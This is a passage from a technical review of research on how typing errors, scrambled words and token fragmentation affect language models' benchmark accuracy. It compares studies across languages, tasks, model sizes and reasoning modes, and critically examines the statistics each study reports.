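The study covers six multiple-choice test sets, 15 kinds of perturbation and eight models. Perturbations accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and more than a quarter in the two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus. They accounted for over half of the variance on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but difficulty accounted for the larger share on the other four test sets.

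"Half of the variance" does not mean that half of the answers changed, as A's 43% from 25 changes shows. A high score can also come from guessing, rather than from a model that understands the question but fails because of typos. A model that guessed afresh on each of 16 versions would have a brittleness score of about 94%. *Brittlebench* attributes the high shares on MMLU and GPQA to saturation, with models now so similar in competence that robustness is the main remaining difference. On questions as hard as GPQA's, guessing is another possible explanation.

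The calculation also assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same input. This is reasonable for the open-weight models, which the researchers scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. But they queried the commercial models through an online interface and asked for the letter of an answer, so any random variation between calls counted toward the brittleness score. Running the clean inputs twice and comparing the answers would have shown how much this variation contributed.

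*Brittlebench* also found that a single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Added quotation marks or line breaks disturbed the order most, with rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.67 when the prompt contained no worked examples (1 would mean an unchanged order). Split words and extra spaces around punctuation disturbed it least, at 0.87 to 0.91. Small score changes could cause some of this reordering, because several of the models were almost level without noise. For example, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B averaged 55.96% and 55.97% on clean prompts with worked examples. The result is a good reason to distrust small gaps on a leaderboard, but it doesn't show that noise reverses large ones.

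### Separating robustness from general accuracy

A more accurate model usually does better on noisy inputs too, whether or not anyone has made it more robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tried to remove this effect. They tested 204 image classifiers and first looked at 78 standard ones, trained on the ImageNet photo collection without any special effort at robustness. For each they plotted accuracy on the ordinary test set against accuracy on a harder one, such as ImageNetV2, a newly collected copy of the original test. The points fell almost exactly on a line. Effective robustness is a model's height above that line:

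ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test, acc₂ is accuracy on the harder one, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy that the line predicts.

They fit the line on a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with the logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). This stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, where a percentage point is harder to gain. If the line for the invented test assumes that noise halves an ordinary model's odds of a right answer, Model A's odds fall from 9 (90 to 10) to 4.5, which predicts an accuracy of 82%. A scored 75%, so its effective robustness is −7 points. B's odds fall from 0.82 to 0.41, which predicts 29%. It scored 33%, so its effective robustness is +4 points. B is more robust by this measure, while A is more robust by the relative drop and the drop above chance. Had ordinary models lost more accuracy than this invented line assumes, A could have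 ranked as more robust here too.

A change in training can raise a model's effective robustness while lowering both of its accuracy scores, so high effective robustness alone does not make a model useful. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, τ = acc₂(new model) − acc₂(original model), and require both numbers to be positive. On a test built from neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Their average relative robustness was −8.5 points, which means that on average they were less accurate on this test than the original models.

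One of their experiments supports the idea that the line captures general accuracy. They trained models on fractions of the ImageNet photographs, from a half down to a thirty-second. Accuracy fell on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but the models stayed on the line.

The method depends heavily on which models define the line. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) applies it to CLIP, a family of models trained on images paired with text, and places them well above the line for ImageNet-trained models. Unlike CLIP, those baseline models were trained on images from the same collection as the ordinary test. The ordinary test is therefore already somewhat unfamiliar to CLIP, which may lower its score there and exaggerate its height above the line. Language models would make this problem worse, since developers train them on different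 and often undisclosed text, and a noise study seldom includes more than a couple of dozen of them.

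## How much do typing errors and scrambled words hurt language models?

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2018) gave scrambled and misspelled text to systems that translated French, German and Czech into English. The translations became much worse, even when the errors were ones people had really made. *PromptRobust* (2023) tested large language models on typos, but it searched for the edits that did the most harm, so its results measure the effect of deliberate attacks rather than ordinary typing errors. Later studies mostly place errors at random, and their results range from almost no loss to near-total failure, sometimes at the same nominal noise rate.

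### One mistyped word in ten

Zhu and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from Meta, Mistral, Google and Alibaba. They used 1,000 questions from each of four test sets and put one typing error in a tenth of the words, either replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key or swapping two adjacent characters. For comparison, they tested the effect of inserting fillers such as "um". The table gives the four models' average accuracy in per cent.

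| Test set | Task | Clean | Wrong key | Swap | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 85.9 | 76.7 | 78.7 | 85.8 |
| PIQA | Choosing the better of two ways to do an everyday task | 79.7 | 63.3 | 63.4 | 79.0 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the likeliest of four continuations | 61.6 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 61.8 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems | 68.6 | 55.7 | 44.4 | 68.2 |

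Typos lowered scores by 7 to 24 points, while fillers never lowered them by as much as one point. Extra length therefore doesn't explain the drop from typos, which Zhu and colleagues attribute mainly to fragmentation.

They also conclude that typos hurt multi-step arithmetic most, but this depends on the measure. Swaps lowered scores most on GSM8K, but wrong keys lowered them more on PIQA (16 points) than on GSM8K (13). Guessing between PIQA's two options scores 50%, and the models scored only 30 points above that without typos. Either kind of typo removed 55% of that margin. On GSM8K, where a guessed number is almost never right, wrong keys removed 19% of the clean score and swaps 35%. As a share of the score above chance, typos hurt performance more on PIQA's questions about everyday tasks than on arithmetic.

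Heavier noise brought the models' scores close to chance. With wrong-key typos in three out of ten words, they averaged 56% on BoolQ, 49% on PIQA and 29% on HellaSwag, where guessing would give about 50%, 50% and 25%. Their GSM8K average fell to 19%.

Part of the arithmetic loss comes from a flaw in the test. A swap can turn 15 into 51, so some answers marked wrong may be correct for the altered problem. Zhu and colleagues examined 237 cases in which a model had solved the clean problem and was then given the same problem with swaps. The models failed in 77% of the cases where a swap changed a number, but they also failed in 33% of the cases where every number was intact, which the flaw cannot explain.

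The size of the loss also varies greatly within this one study. With swaps in one word out of ten, Llama-3.1-8B loses 28 points in the main GSM8K experiment, and 1, 14 and 34 points in three side experiments on the same test set. The side experiments used 100 to 500 problems each, too many for chance to explain a range this wide. Zhu and colleagues mention that some of their experiments used different questions and prompt templates, so the wording around a question may matter as much as the typos in it. A figure such as a 28-point loss from one typo in ten words holds only for a particular setup.

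### Typing on twelve keyboards

Performance fell less in the largest multilingual study. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open-weight models on text with typing errors generated by their tool, MulTypo. The models came from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, and none had more than 13 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to predict text, and half were the instruction-tuned versions, trained further to follow requests. The five tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI), reading comprehension (Belebele), exam questions (MMMLU), arithmetic (MGSM) and translation (Flores200). Each prompt included three worked examples.

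With typos in 10% of words, the instruction-tuned models lost 4% to 10% of their average score, depending on model family and size. Zhao and colleagues found that typos affected sentence inference the least, and that arithmetic was among the tasks they affected most. The Qwen models' scores on XNLI, an inference test, barely changed with typos in 10% of words. Their scores on MGSM, an arithmetic test, fell from about 40% to 27% with typos in 70% of words.

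Guessing also complicates the comparison between tasks. Inference looks sturdy partly because XNLI has three possible answers, so a model that guesses still scores 33%. Gemma 3 4B, a mid-sized model in its family, fell from 55.8% on XNLI at the lightest noise level to 43.2% at the heaviest, losing more than half of its margin over guessing. On arithmetic, it fell from 53.8% to 38.8%, a relative drop of 28%.

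Zhao and colleagues also checked their generator against real errors. They took pairs of wrong and corrected words from Wikipedia's edit history, inserted the wrong words into the test questions, and compared the results with those for MulTypo and for a naive generator that ignores keyboard layout. These are Gemma 3 4B's arithmetic scores, averaged over languages:

| Words with typos | Naive typos | Wikipedia errors | MulTypo |
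|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

MulTypo was the mildest of the three in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and noise rate, although the paper's stated conclusion is that its effects generally lie between those of the other two. Keyboard simulation may therefore understate the harm from real errors. However, the comparison is imperfect because the Wikipedia collection includes replacements of one word by another with a different meaning, and MulTypo never changes numbers, which matters most in arithmetic.

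Instruction tuning raised scores but did not make the models more robust. The tuned Gemma models fell from about 48% to 33% on arithmetic when 40% of words had typos, and in many cases tuned models lost at least as many points as their base versions. Because the tuned models started higher, a larger drop in points does not necessarily mean that tuning made them more fragile. Adding three worked examples to the prompt also raised the scores of the Gemma and Qwen models, but the gap between clean and noisy text stayed nearly the same.

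The differences between languages were clearer. Averaged over the three model families, typos in one word out of ten reduced scores by 2% in English, about 4% in German, French and Greek, 7% in Arabic, 9% in Hindi, and 11% in Russian and Bengali. Zhao and colleagues attribute the pattern to the amount of training text and to familiarity with the Latin script. Greek doesn't fit the second explanation well, because it has its own script. Its small loss may be due to an easier mix of tasks, since MGSM has no Greek version. The pattern also varied between model families. Qwen lost 5.6% in English but only 3.3% in French and 4.7% in Russian, while Gemma scored slightly higher in English with typos than without, presumably by chance.

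Translation gave a cleaner comparison because the task was the same in both directions. The Gemma models handled typing errors in the source text better when translating from English than when translating into it.

### Korean, Japanese and Chinese input

Korean typing errors can happen inside a written character. Each character is a syllable block made of two or more letters, called jamo, which the typist enters one at a time. The word *gamgi* ("a cold") has two blocks. Missing one key turns the first block, *gam*, into *ga*, which is also a valid block, so the error isn't obvious. Typing two keys in the wrong order can break a block into separate letters.

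Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, applied five such errors to KMMLU, a set of 35,030 four-option questions from Korean examinations. They altered 5 to 25% of the syllables in each question and left the answer options unchanged. Accuracy fell steadily in all four models as the noise rate rose. The drop reached 10 points for EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, a Korean–English model from LG, and 7 points for the multilingual Qwen3-4B. With this many questions, sampling error is only about half a point.

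Deleting the spaces between words was the exception. It hardly affected accuracy at any deletion rate, although Lee and Lee consider it disruptive for human readers. They suggest that Korean tokenizers recover many of the word boundaries.

In Japanese, too, the harm depended on the type of error. Mibayashi and Ohshima tested 11 models on 384 questions with a nominal noise rate of 10%. Swapped and replaced keys consistently lowered accuracy, while same-sounding words, English typed in Japanese input mode and full-width letters had little effect. One reason may be that these three errors could affect less of the text. The program took same-sounding words only from a prepared list, and the other two errors affect only Latin letters or digits, which are rare in many Japanese questions. The swaps may also have been harsher than real typing errors, because the program chose two positions in the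 romanised text at random, and they did not have to be adjacent.

For Chinese, Zhu and colleagues report that Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on 100 elementary arithmetic problems fell from 94% to 64%, again with a 10% noise rate. Their "keyboard" error replaced a character with one that has a nearby number in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Most people type Chinese by entering its pronunciation, so they make different mistakes, and the 30-point drop is weak evidence of how ordinary typing errors would affect the model.

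### When every word is scrambled

Some models can solve arithmetic problems in text that looks like nonsense. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, shuffled all the letters within words of GSM8K problems. They altered only words of three or more letters and left the digits alone. At full strength, the earlier example sentence about the train to Leeds might become:

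Het nirta to Dseel vselea mfro mtalforp rouf reatf hncul.

With every eligible word shuffled like this, DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes out its reasoning, solved 90.4% of the problems, down from 94.4% on clean text. DeepSeek-Chat, which answers more directly, fell from 96.3% to 82.6%. Other models did far worse. Llama-3.1-70B dropped from 93.6% to 35.8%, and Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, dropped from 59.0% to less than 1%.

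Typos did more harm than shuffling in this study because Zhuo and colleagues made four changes to every chosen word. They deleted a letter, replaced another with a similar-looking or nearby character, swapped two neighbouring letters and inserted a random one, which could turn "platform" into "p1tafqrm". DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 74.8% of the problems when 30% of the eligible words were altered this way, and only 16.0% when all of them were. Making just one of the four changes, even to every eligible word, lowered accuracy by no more than about 40%. Deletion was the most harmful and insertion the least. Deletion and replacement destroy information that the model then has to guess from context, whereas shuffling keeps every letter.

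Having seen the problems in training may also have helped. GSM8K has been public since 2021, and a model could recognise a problem it had seen before from the numbers and a few readable fragments. Testing with new problems would show how much of the result comes from reading the altered text rather than remembering the problem.

People can also read some scrambled text, but more slowly. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding Wrods With Jubmled Lettres*, measured how fast students read sentences with transposed letters. Reading slowed by about 11% when the transposed letters were inside words, 26% when they were at the ends and 36% when they were at the beginnings. Full shuffling is much harsher because it rearranges all the letters in each word, including the first and last. Zhuo and colleagues describe the result as almost unreadable for humans, though they did not test this with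 people.

How hard a text is for people to read is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will handle it. Swapping one pair of letters in every tenth word hardly slows a reader, but it cut GSM8K scores by a third for the four small models that Zhu and colleagues tested. The best model in the scrambling experiment lost only four points on text that most people would have to decode word by word.

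### Does a reasoning mode help?

Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Zhu and colleagues found that typos hurt OpenAI's GPT-5.4 more in this mode, even though the extra steps give it time to work out what the user meant. With wrong keys in one word out of ten, its accuracy fell by 14.7 points in reasoning mode and 9.3 points in standard mode.

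| Test set | Standard: clean → typos | Drop | Reasoning: clean → typos | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 88 → 77 | 11 | 89 → 70 | 19 |
| PIQA | 95 → 79 | 16 | 91 → 83 | 8 |
| HellaSwag | 83 → 77 | 6 | 86 → 63 | 23 |
| GSM8K | 97 → 93 | 4 | 96 → 87 | 9 |
| Average | 90.8 → 81.5 | 9.3 | 90.5 → 75.8 | 14.7 |

These results come from only 100 questions per test set. Treating the four average scores as independent gives a 95% interval of about ± 7 points around the 5.5-point difference between the drops, which includes zero. The true interval is probably narrower because the questions are paired. If the typos never turned a wrong answer into a right one, the interval would be about ± 4.5 points and would just exclude zero. A handful of such changes would widen it enough to include zero again.

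Most of the difference also comes from one test set, HellaSwag. Without it, the average drop is 10.3 points in standard mode and 12.0 in reasoning mode. On PIQA, the drop was half as large in reasoning mode. These results give good reason to doubt that reasoning protected GPT-5.4 on these tests, but they are only weak evidence that it made the drop worse.

The drop in a model's score can be misleading when comparing ways of prompting it. When GPT-4o, an older model, had to answer GSM8K problems directly, it scored 42% on clean text and 40% on text with swaps, a loss of two points. When prompted to work step by step, it scored 90% and 70%, a loss of 20 points. Working step by step led to a bigger drop, but the score on noisy text was still 30 points higher than with direct answers.

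Zhuo and colleagues found that reasoning mode mostly helps. When they made four edits to each of 30% of the eligible words, reasoning mode raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 50.3% to 68.4% and Qwen3-30B's from 48.2% to 61.6%. These gains are far larger than sampling error, since GSM8K's test set has about 1,300 problems. The benefit disappeared when they shuffled every eligible word. Qwen3-235B then solved 71.6% of the problems in standard mode and 58.0% in reasoning mode.

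The amount of noise cannot explain why the two studies disagree, because Zhuo and colleagues altered more words and changed each one more heavily. A better explanation is that they left digits alone, so a model that deciphered the words could still reach the expected answer. In the other study, swaps could turn 15 into 51, and a model cannot recover the original number by reasoning. On GSM8K with swaps, GPT-5.4 lost 15 points in standard mode and 23 in reasoning mode.

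The tasks also differ. Wrong keys hurt reasoning mode most on HellaSwag, where the model has to judge which continuation sounds most natural, and Zhuo and colleagues tested nothing similar. A model may have more chances to notice that a garbled word must be "cups" during a long calculation than when choosing between four sentences.

The setups for the smaller models probably differed too. Qwen3.5-9B solved 84.5% of clean GSM8K problems in Zhu and colleagues' study, while the older and slightly smaller Qwen3-8B solved 93.2% in the other. Zhu and colleagues' prompts or answer limits may have restricted how much their models could reason, giving them less chance to recover from an error. No one has yet run the same models on both kinds of noise with the same prompts, which would show how much each of these differences matters.

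### Short commands and program descriptions

A typo in a short command can damage the word that carries most of the meaning. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 models on matching voice assistant requests, such as setting an alarm, to one of 60 possible intentions. The requests averaged about seven words. Random typos lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 25.9 points in the models they name, though they do not state how many typos they added.

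They conclude that clean accuracy does not predict robustness to typos. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the best score on clean text, 71.8%, but typos lowered it by 11.7 points, to about 60%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost only 1.3 points, falling from 62.4% to about 61%.

This evidence does not fully support the conclusion. It compares individual models rather than measuring a correlation across all of them, and it uses only 500 requests and one random seed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the smallest drop among the 28 models with reasonable accuracy on clean input, so its drop would probably be larger with a second seed.

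The model that lost 25.9 points, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was a reasoning model. Ganesh and colleagues limited every model to 20 tokens of output, and a smaller model of the same kind scored zero on clean requests because it reached the limit before answering. If typos make such a model generate more reasoning, the limit may also explain some of the larger model's loss.

Other changes did little. Swapping adjacent words lowered scores by 2.2 points on average, and removing punctuation had a negligible effect. Changing everything to lower case had exactly zero effect in all 28 models, which suggests that the requests were already in lower case.

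Some of the strongest models have been tested on programming tasks. In *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added keyboard typos to HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks that a computer checks by running the model's program. The typos altered about 35% of the words in the task descriptions. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved on the first attempt.

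| Model | Clean | Typos | Fewer tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 85.4 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 87.8 | 16 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 97.6 | 90.2 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.2 | 95.1 | 5 |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly the same on clean descriptions but 7 points apart on descriptions with typos. Chance could produce a gap of about 5 points between their drops in score, so Claude was probably more robust here, but by an uncertain margin. Yang and colleagues do not mention keeping typos out of the code in the task descriptions. If a typo changed the name of the function the model had to write, a correct program that used the mistyped name would fail the check.

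They also replaced words with near-synonyms, such as "sequent" for "consecutive", to imitate non-native speakers who are unsure of usage. This lowered GPT-5's score by 4.9 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by only 0.6. They tested typos and odd synonyms together on only one model, the small DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. Typos alone lowered its score from 64.0% to 53.0%, odd synonyms alone to 54.3%, and both together to 47.5%. The combined loss of 16.5 points is less than the sum of the separate losses, 20.7, so the two did not make each other worse. Odd synonyms only roughly imitate second-language English, in which people also make mistakes in grammar and word order.

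### Do larger models cope better?

Larger models nearly always score higher on noisy text, but that alone does not mean they keep a larger share of their clean score. The Qwen3 family has the longest series of model sizes, and Zhuo and colleagues tested it with reasoning mode off. The percentages in brackets are shares of the clean score.

| Qwen3 model | Clean | Four edits in 30% of words | All words shuffled |
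|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 59.0 | 17.2 (29%) | 0.8 (1%) |
| 1.7B | 77.4 | 30.1 (39%) | 3.1 (4%) |
| 4B | 90.9 | 33.1 (36%) | 7.1 (8%) |
| 8B | 93.2 | 45.9 (49%) | 14.0 (15%) |
| 14B | 94.7 | 54.0 (57%) | 26.7 (28%) |
| 32B | 95.8 | 62.0 (65%) | 62.2 (65%) |
| 235B | 94.8 | 50.3 (53%) | 71.6 (76%) |

Among models with 8 billion parameters or more, accuracy on clean text hardly changes with size, but the ability to read shuffled words rises from 14% to 72%. The 32B model beat the 235B model at every level of typos, although Zhuo and colleagues write that larger models are consistently more robust. The 235B model may have done worse on typos because it uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for each token, but it did better on shuffled words.

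Other results on model size are mixed. In the multilingual study by Zhao and colleagues, typos in one word out of ten cut the smallest Gemma model's score by 9.9% and the largest's by 3.7%. The largest OLMo model also lost a smaller share of its score than the smallest, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%. Larger Qwen models did cope better on harder mathematics problems from the American AIME competition, though the test had only 60 problems per language. In Korean, the 7.8-billion-parameter EXAONE model lost more points to transposed letters than the 2.4-billion-parameter one. Lee and Lee take this as evidence that size gives no protection, but measuring the loss in points penalizes the model that started with the higher score.

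How much typos appear to hurt a model depends on the measure. Yang and colleagues tested six open-weight models, with 1.3 to 235 billion parameters, on the programming benchmark HumanEval. Typos lowered scores by 10 to 19 points, with no clear trend by model size. As a share of the score without typos, the loss was 17% for the smallest model, 23% for the next smallest and 11% for the largest. On MBPP, a second programming benchmark, the largest model lost 15 points, while the other five lost 4 or fewer.

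Typing errors can still hurt large models. Llama-3.3-70B lost 13 points on GSM8K when Zhu and colleagues swapped letters in one word out of ten, though it lost only 1 point to wrong-key typos. They again used a sample of 100 problems. GPT-5.4, the newest model in any of these studies, lost an average of 9 points in standard mode, less than the 11 to 15 points that the four small open-weight models lost to the same typos.

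## Why can one wrong letter change a model's answer?

A word with one letter out of place can become a completely different series of tokens. Most current language models use byte-pair encoding, in which the tokenizer first splits text into bytes (in English, single letters) and then joins neighbouring pieces by applying a fixed list of merges in order. The list is made by counting which pieces most often occur together in a large collection of text. Real vocabularies range from about 33,000 tokens for Mistral-7B to 256,000 for Gemma-2-9B, but an example with four invented merges is enough to show what happens to "apple" when the "e" comes two letters too early.

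| Merge | apple | apepl |
|---|---|---|
| Start | a, p, p, l, e | a, p, e, p, l |
| 1. a + p | ap, p, l, e | ap, e, p, l |
| 2. p + l | ap, pl, e | ap, e, pl |
| 3. pl + e | ap, ple | ap, e, pl |
| 4. ap + ple | apple | ap, e, pl |

A tokenizer may split a misspelling of "apple" into "ap", "e" and "pl", for example (Zhuo and colleagues). The correct word has a single embedding, which the model learned from thousands of sentences about fruit. The misspelling has three embeddings that come from other words, and the model must use them and the rest of the sentence to infer that the writer meant "apple". According to the fragmentation account, this splitting is the main reason typos do so much harm.

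### Wrong letters against missing words

At a noise rate of 10%, Tao and colleagues found that each wrong character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while each deleted word changed only 1.0 to 1.7. A wrong letter is thus roughly two to three times as disruptive to the token sequence as a deleted word. The gap at equal noise rates, described in the first section, is wider because the same rate alters more characters than words.

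If the tokenizer matters this much, models with different tokenizers should respond similarly to missing words but differently to wrong letters. Tao and colleagues found this pattern, which they call universality under word noise. The table gives the coefficient of variation between models, so a low value means their scores followed nearly the same curve.

| Models | Dropped words | Random characters |
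|---|---|---|
| 18 language models | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Nine sentence-embedding models | 2.2% | 14.2% |
| Eight encoders before shared training | 14.3% | 29.7% |
| The same eight after shared training | 2.8% | 13.0% |

The eight encoders, which turn text into lists of numbers, came from six pretraining methods. Tao and colleagues gave them the same further training on 50,000 pairs of sentences, which taught them to produce similar lists for sentences with related meanings. Afterwards the encoders responded almost identically to dropped words but still differed under character noise. Tao and colleagues attribute this difference to the tokenizers, which the training had not changed.

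Another experiment varied the damage to the tokens while keeping the share of wrong characters fixed. When the wrong characters came in blocks of 12 instead of singly, they affected fewer words and changed about half as many tokens. The variation between the nine embedding models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%.

The evidence is weaker for language models than for embedding models. When Tao and colleagues scaled the language models' curves in a different way, the variation was 5.7% for words and 7.0% for characters, a small difference. Their results for individual models also fit the account poorly. The seven Qwen2.5 models share a tokenizer, so they split every typo in the same way, yet the shift in their output probabilities at 10% character noise ranged from 0.27 to 0.36. That covers about four-fifths of the range for all 18 models, which was 0.24 to 0.36.

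The number of changed tokens is also a poor measure of how much an edit damages the meaning. Tao and colleagues compared word edits with character edits that changed the same number of tokens, and found that the word edits moved a model's representation of the text about three times as far. They accept that token damage is only part of the explanation.

### Broken tokens and attention

Zhu and colleagues investigated how broken tokens lead to wrong answers. At every layer, a language model updates the values at each token by mixing in information from earlier tokens, and the weights in this mixture are called attention. When one word in ten contained a swap, tokens from misspelled words received between 10% of the attention (in Llama-3.1-8B) and 31% (in Qwen3.5-9B). In one arithmetic problem, typos increased the number of tokens from 48 to 63, and the broken tokens received 67% of the attention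 in the layers examined. The model answered 4, a number copied from the problem, instead of 14.

Zhu and colleagues call this attention diversion, but the amount of diverted attention does not predict how much accuracy falls. Llama-3.1-8B diverted less attention on GSM8K than on BoolQ but lost more accuracy on GSM8K. When the researchers reduced the attention weight on unusual tokens, accuracy fell further, by up to 31 points on GSM8K, presumably because a model needs those pieces to work out the word.

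Typos also increase the number of tokens in a text, which might itself hurt performance. To separate the effect of length from that of the typos, Zhu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B five versions of the same 500 GSM8K problems, including one padded with neutral words to match the length of the mistyped versions.

| Version | Average tokens | New tokens, as a share of the clean text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
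| Clean | 59 | 0% | 69.4% |
| Fillers | 63 | 1.0% | 68.6% |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 1.0% | 66.2% |
| Wrong keys | 62 | 8.0% | 64.2% |
| Swaps | 62 | 7.9% | 68.2% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that fragmentation, not length, causes the loss of accuracy, because wrong keys lowered accuracy more than padding did. The difference is two points, or ten problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. Swaps broke as many tokens as wrong keys did, yet the model scored two points higher with swaps than with padding. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the swap result does not fit their explanation, and rely instead on a regression over 4,160 cases in which a model had solved the clean version.

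In that regression, an increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation nearly doubled the odds of a wrong answer. Controlling for the change in length made the effect stronger. But the regression covers noise rates from 5% to 30% and does not include the noise rate as a predictor. Heavier noise increases fragmentation, but it also destroys more letters and alters more numbers, so the regression cannot separate the effect of fragmentation from the effects of this other damage.

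A larger problem is that the size of the drop varies between experiments. Wrong keys in one word out of ten lowered Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score by 18 points in the main experiment, 5 points in the length experiment and 38 points in an experiment on embeddings. The model's score on clean text also varied, from about 70% in the first two experiments to 80% in the third. The previous section described a similar range for swaps, and Zhu and colleagues don't establish what causes the variation. A two-point effect means little when some unidentified feature of the setup can change the result by 33 points.

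### Restoring attention, tokens or both

Zhu and colleagues also ran each of 100 GSM8K problems twice, once clean and once with swaps, and matched the tokens of the two versions. They then repeated the noisy run using the clean run's attention scores, its embeddings, or both. The table gives the share of the lost accuracy that each change recovered. A negative figure means the change lowered accuracy further.

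| Model | Lost to swaps | Clean attention | Clean embeddings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34 points | −41% | +56% | +71% |
| Mistral-7B | 24 points | −25% | +25% | +54% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 points | −59% | −27% | +45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 points | −164% | +21% | −50% |

For Llama, clean embeddings recovered 19 of the 34 points lost (56%). Clean attention alone made results worse in all four models, although the interval for Mistral includes zero. Zhu and colleagues explain that the model then attends to the right positions, but the tokens there are wrong. They conclude that typos damage both the content of the tokens and the attention to them, and that repairing only one helps little.

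The figures are too uncertain to support all of these conclusions. Clean embeddings gave a statistically clear improvement only in Llama. Restoring both embeddings and attention should recover nearly everything, because the model then has nearly the clean problem again. It recovered about half to 70% in three models and apparently nothing in Qwen, though the interval for Qwen is very wide. The procedure itself probably disturbs the models, since it has to fit the clean tokens into a text of a different length, and this disturbance may also cause some of the harm from clean attention. Still, the results suggest that attention is not a separate fault that could be corrected while the tokens stay broken.

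### Breaking up words without misspelling them

A simpler way to test fragmentation is to break up the tokens without changing the spelling. Zhuo and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B the GSM8K problems with every character as a separate token. It solved 91.4% of them, compared with 94.1% under normal tokenization. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 93.6% to 88.3%. When they split each word at a random point and tokenized the two halves separately, both models stayed within one percentage point of their normal scores.

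Fragmentation alone probably doesn't explain the damage. Splitting every word into letters lowered Qwen3-30B's score by less than 3 points, while heavy typos in 30% of the eligible words, the test described in the previous section, lowered it by 46.

Smaller models do less well when text is split into single-character tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on 20 test sets. On average, Qwen2.5-7B kept 90.8% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B 79.4% and OLMo-2-7B 62.0%. Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K fell 16 points, from 82% to 66%. It lost about as much, 18 points, to wrong keys in the main experiment of Zhu and colleagues, where only one word in ten had a typo. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed, but it suggests that broken tokens aren't the whole problem. If they were, breaking up ten times as many words would have done far more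 harm.

Models acquire this tolerance during training, even though their training text is always split the standard way. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* followed OLMo-2-7B through pretraining and compared its internal states for different splits of the same programming task. In most layers the states moved closer together as training went on, but they never became identical, and in the final layer they moved apart. Typos produced the same pattern. The finished model failed more often with unusual splits than with the standard one, though with some unusual splits it solved tasks that it otherwise failed.

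Unusual token splits harmed OLMo-2-7B more than typos did on the HumanEval programming tasks, although the comparison is uneven because the typos affected only the plain-language part of each task. The result still contrasts with the one for Qwen3-30B. How much harm fragmentation does by itself depends on the model, and OLMo-2-7B was the weakest of the three that Zheng and colleagues tested.

A model's standard way of splitting text into tokens is not always the best one. Llama-3.1 splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right instead, as people do when they write 8,492,079,913, accuracy on ten-digit additions and subtractions rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

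### Letters and numbers that context cannot replace

Splitting "apple" into five tokens keeps all its letters in order, whereas a typo changes the letters or their order. As the previous section described, typos that destroyed letters did more harm than shuffling, which kept every letter.

Zhuo and colleagues also showed that a wrong letter is most harmful when it shares a token with correct ones. In a stress test, they inserted a capital A after every character of the GSM8K problems, and Qwen3-30B solved only 3.2%. Inserting two As each time was less harmful, although it doubled the noise, because the tokenizer had often merged the single As with the real letters next to them. Forcing every character into its own token helped, even though it fragmented the text more, and single As were then no longer more harmful than double ones.

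Zhu and colleagues also found that the errors that added the most tokens did not reduce accuracy the most. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on 100 GSM8K problems. With character confusions like those in scanned text in 20% of words, the text had 15% new tokens and accuracy was 93%, compared with 95% on clean text. Swaps in 10% of words added only 5% new tokens, but accuracy fell to 79%. Replacing words with others that sound the same broke no tokens, and accuracy was 93% to 94%.

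Zhu and colleagues suggest that scanning errors produce pieces that the model has often seen, while swaps produce unfamiliar ones, but they did not test this separately. Alternatively, the swaps may have altered more of the numbers.

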